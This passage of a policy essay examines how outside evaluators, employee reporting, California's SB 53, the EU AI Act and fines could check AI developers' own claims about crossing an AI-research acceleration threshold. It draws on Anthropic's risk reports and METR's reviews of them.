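Developers' self-assessments are harder to check in AI. A supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with the defaults that follow, and a back-checker in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. If a laboratory reports that AI has increased its research speed by 1.8 times, no later event will reveal that the true figure was 2.2. The Gujarat experiment also had dozens of audit firms to choose from and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. AI has only a few leading developers and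 a few organisations qualified to examine them.

Some of the Gujarat design could still work. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body outside the companies could assign evaluators and set their fees. For the invented laboratory, a second evaluator could repeat one of the five measurements each quarter, chosen at random after the laboratory had submitted all five. If managers distorted the same measurement every quarter, the chance of a back-check on it within a year would be

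1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%

The second evaluator would need the raw records, since repeating a calculation on data that the laboratory had already filtered would reproduce the error.

### Outside tests before release

Developers already use several outside checks, but none of the four in the table gives the checker the power to force a declaration.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see | Whether it can publish |
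|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Usually the developer | The model, and sometimes internal results | Usually, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Required review of an Anthropic risk report | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Yes, except confidential information |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | At the highest level, most of what its own risk staff can see | Depends on the level of access |
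| Employees who report concerns | Nobody | Whatever their jobs let them see | Mainly to managers or the authorities |

The UK's AI Security Institute funds its tests with public money. METR has said it doesn't charge AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Developers normally pay commercial testers, which is closer to the old arrangement in Gujarat.

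Tests before release work best for dangers that a tester can find in the model itself, such as hacking ability. They are much less useful for an AI research threshold based on the pace of progress. A tester might find that a model can complete a month-long research task, but would not know how often the company's staff use it for such tasks or whether their research has sped up.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

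An outside review of a risk report can examine the company's reasoning as well as its models. Anthropic requires one only when it has found that a model in the report is past the AI research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. If Anthropic is late in finding that a model has passed the threshold, that can also delay the review that might have caught the mistake.

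Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a public or private review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. This power is useful because the trust can act before management declares anything. But the trust has to suspect a problem first, and it gets much of its information from company briefings.

Anthropic's November declaration may not have settled whether its next risk report needs an external review. The declaration concerned the company's overall progress, but Anthropic ties the review requirement to individual models. A company could argue that its research had accelerated enough to meet the threshold but that no single model in the report had met it. A summary elsewhere in the policy includes externally reviewed risk reports among the company's plans once the threshold is met, without mentioning redactions, but it only summarizes other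 commitments. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning a review anyway.

The terms of a required review are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must share the report with the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential information, but not from criticising its conduct.

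METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report, both voluntary but on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

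METR had much wider access for the second review, which covered automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted heavily in METR's wider investigation, published the same day. The lack of redactions in the review with less access doesn't mean that it was more open, because its reviewers had less confidential information to reveal.

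METR published its review of the research section on November 5, 113 days after the date the risk report described. The review found that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in mid-July, but this finding came too late to affect decisions made that summer. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review appeared. METR's findings may have influenced the declaration, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had to tell investors about important risks. The timing alone is not enough to determine which pressure mattered more.

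### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI soon pledged to do the same. Anthropic reported in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some information about its computing power and training, so it wants outsiders to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions.

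The METR team has six people, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian report. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but excludes user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their publications, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, adds that the team has laptops, office space and the company's internal tools. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the evaluators as openly as they would to colleagues.

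Not every evaluator has these rights. Elbadil describes three levels of evaluator, with only METR at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, where SecureBio does narrower reviews, need Anthropic's approval before publishing. Saying that independent evaluators have examined a model could therefore refer to very different kinds of scrutiny.

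Embedded evaluators can detect selective measurement more easily than other outsiders can. They may learn about a survey that managers discarded, or see that staff are using a stronger model than the one described in the latest system card. They can also object before the developer makes a decision. But without details of a model's architecture, they may struggle to tell how much of its improvement came from automated research and how much from a new design.

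The arrangement has had little time to produce results. METR's November report on the pace of research shows what deep access can achieve, but it came from a separate project that began earlier in the year, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced. OpenAI has said it will let third parties evaluate its models, but it does not seem to have published terms as detailed as Anthropic's.

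### Captured auditors, scarce experts and secrets

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt those people's views. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Elbadil reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. But those examiners work for a public authority and can draw on its powers, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

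Anthropic tries to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies. That excludes the worst conflicts, but even an organisation that takes no fees may need access to companies' systems to do its most valuable work, and companies could be less willing to grant it after harsh reports. METR has published an uncomfortable finding about Anthropic, which is evidence against capture so far. Limiting how long an evaluator can serve might help, but Gujarat already had such a limit when 29 percent of readings were false. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would address the conflict more directly.

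Random assignment needs several qualified evaluators, and few exist for AI. If only three organisations could do the work, a developer would still get its favourite a third of the time. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broader reviews of its reports. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by promising to use them. Anthropic's work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture could help build this capacity, but experience in auditing ordinary businesses doesn't by itself qualify a firm to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

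Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to checking AI research than to checking pollution, because explaining why research has sped up could help rivals speed up too. One compromise is for the evaluator to publish its own figure for the speed-up and a finding of "met", "not met" or "uncertain", even if it has to withhold the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could then check a sample of the work, so readers would still need to trust somebody but would not have to rely on a single organisation.

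A developer could also commit in advance to act on the evaluator's finding. The invented laboratory might agree to move 10 percent of its researchers if either its own measurement or the evaluator's reached the lower threshold. Managers could still dispute the result, but they would have to start the response first.

### What employees can report

Employees can notice things that an outside evaluator never thinks to ask about. Anthropic lets staff report policy breaches anonymously, offers more than one recipient for these reports, and promises to protect staff from retaliation. Its board receives quarterly updates on the reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

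Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Before that, it promised to share them with all staff who held regular security clearance. Cleared staff outside the smaller group now receive a version with minimal redactions. The change may protect sensitive information, but fewer people can now compare the full report with what they know.

The number of readers matters less than what they know. If 200 people could each recognise an omission and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200, assuming they act independently). If only ten people knew that managers had discarded a survey because its results were inconvenient, the chance would be about 10 percent. Most readers of the finished report would have no reason to suspect that the survey existed.

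California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who go to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. An engineer on another team who sees the discarded survey may not have the same protection under this law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

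These protections work best when somebody has hidden or falsified a result. They help less against motivated judgement, because an employee who thinks managers chose the wrong baseline may have a technical disagreement to report but no breach of the policy.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would protect many managers who sincerely trusted a survey with a convenient result.

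The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They are also generally expected to have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

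| Rule | Maximum penalty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
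| White House accord | None | Signed in September 2026 |

New York's law resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks the pledge faces no legal penalty.

Neither California nor the EU seems to have publicly fined a developer under these rules. The clearest known test in California is the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Attorney General has announced no finding on it. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under California's law, so a watchdog that finds a breach can publish it but can't seek those penalties itself.

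The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict the model's availability. It could therefore impose much of what a declaration would require, even if the developer never made one. These powers mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far they apply when an American laboratory uses a model only for its own research.

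### Laws that enforce the developer's own words

SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks, but lets them decide most of what those frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could check staff records to see whether the invented laboratory had kept a promise to move 30 percent of its researchers by a certain date. But the laboratory could probably meet a promise to "consider appropriate additional investment in safety" by holding one meeting.

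Thresholds that depend on the developer's judgement, such as Anthropic's for AI research, create a similar difficulty. Even if a critic showed that the evidence pointed to a doubling, Anthropic could reply that it had not determined that its threshold was met. A court might still find that the company had acted dishonestly or ignored its own procedures, but either would be harder to prove than a missed date.

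A developer can also write a separate document for legal purposes, as Anthropic did with its Frontier Compliance Framework. This can be legitimate, because statutes define catastrophic risk in particular ways and Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the worst dangers. But the legal penalties may not apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin argues, in a list of criticisms discussed by thezvi, that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the law would be weakest for internally deployed models, which matter most to an AI research threshold.

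Requiring developers to follow their frameworks is still useful because it makes an honest promise harder to ignore. But it also gives them a reason to promise less, especially when fines are larger. A law could limit this by setting some minimum terms, such as quarterly measurements, a published method and a fixed deadline for reporting results. Legislators could require companies to measure acceleration without deciding how much of it is dangerous.

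### Explaining a revision and listing its changes

SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new text within 30 days, with a justification. This gives readers a reason for the revision but doesn't ensure that they learn everything it changed. The invented laboratory might write: "We have updated our measurement rules to reflect scientific progress and reduce unnecessary disruption." That could be a true and adequate justification for all three of these changes:

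| Old rule | New rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Measure research speed every quarter | Measure it every year | Weaker |
| Use the mean of five methods | Use the lowest of five methods | Weaker |
| Publish the result within 30 days | Publish the result within 14 days | Stronger |

A duty to list each change would require the table as well as the sentence. Readers could then see that the laboratory would publish its results faster but be much less likely to act on them. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this. Signatories must explain how and why they changed a framework, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. But a developer could probably describe its changes in general terms, without identifying every commitment it changed.

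Zhu's study found that developers' own accounts fail to clearly identify most material changes, and Zhu proposes that the law require a list of those changes and their direction. California's SB 53, which requires developers to justify revisions, doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Developers left 60 percent of changes unclear or unmentioned in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five afterwards. Eight revisions by different companies are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

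The list would also help auditors. An auditor who compares a company's conduct only with the current text can find full compliance even if the company weakened its promise a month earlier. Developers already know what they have edited, so the list would take little work to produce. They might hide important changes among hundreds of trivial ones or dispute whether a change was a weakening, but regulators could check the list against the two versions. The AI Office already receives both versions from companies that have signed the Code.

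### How large a fine has to be

The earlier model of the decision to declare can include a fine. In it, declaring costs the developer C = $100 million, and staying silent about a model that has crossed the threshold costs it H = $200 million. Let F be the fine for failing to declare and q the chance that a regulator detects the failure and imposes it. The developer now declares when

p × (H + q × F) > C

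where p is again the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a $1 million fine adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of silence:

100 / (200 + 0.5) ≈ 49.9%

Without the fine, the developer would declare at 50 percent, so the fine makes almost no difference. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with annual sales of $40 billion. It would lower the point at which the company declares to

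100 / (200 + 600) = 12.5%

| Fine | Chance that the developer has to pay it | Developer declares above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| $1 million | 50% | 49.9% |
| 100 violations at $1 million each | 50% | 40% |
| $1.2 billion | 10% | 31% |
| $1.2 billion | 50% | 12.5% |
| $1.2 billion | 90% | 8% |

Better audits and larger fines can substitute for each other, since deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Vague wording in a developer's framework weakens both by making a violation harder to prove. If a regulator had a 50 percent chance of discovering that a model had crossed the threshold, and a 40 percent chance of then persuading a court that the developer had broken its framework, the overall chance of a fine would be 20 percent. The developer would then wait until p reached about 23 percent, even with $1.2 billion at stake.

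The fine would have to be $19.6 billion, or nearly half a year's turnover, to make the developer declare at 1 percent, as society would want in the original example. A fine that large could also encourage developers to avoid tests that might produce evidence against them, unless the law also punished developers for skipping tests.

Even the $1.2 billion fine might not be enough if declaring meant a long pause. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 billion in about nine days. If declaring cost that much, a developer that cared only about its own costs would never declare, because its expected loss from staying silent would be at most $800 million. Society would still want a declaration once p passed 10 percent, so a regulator would need the power to order the pause directly.
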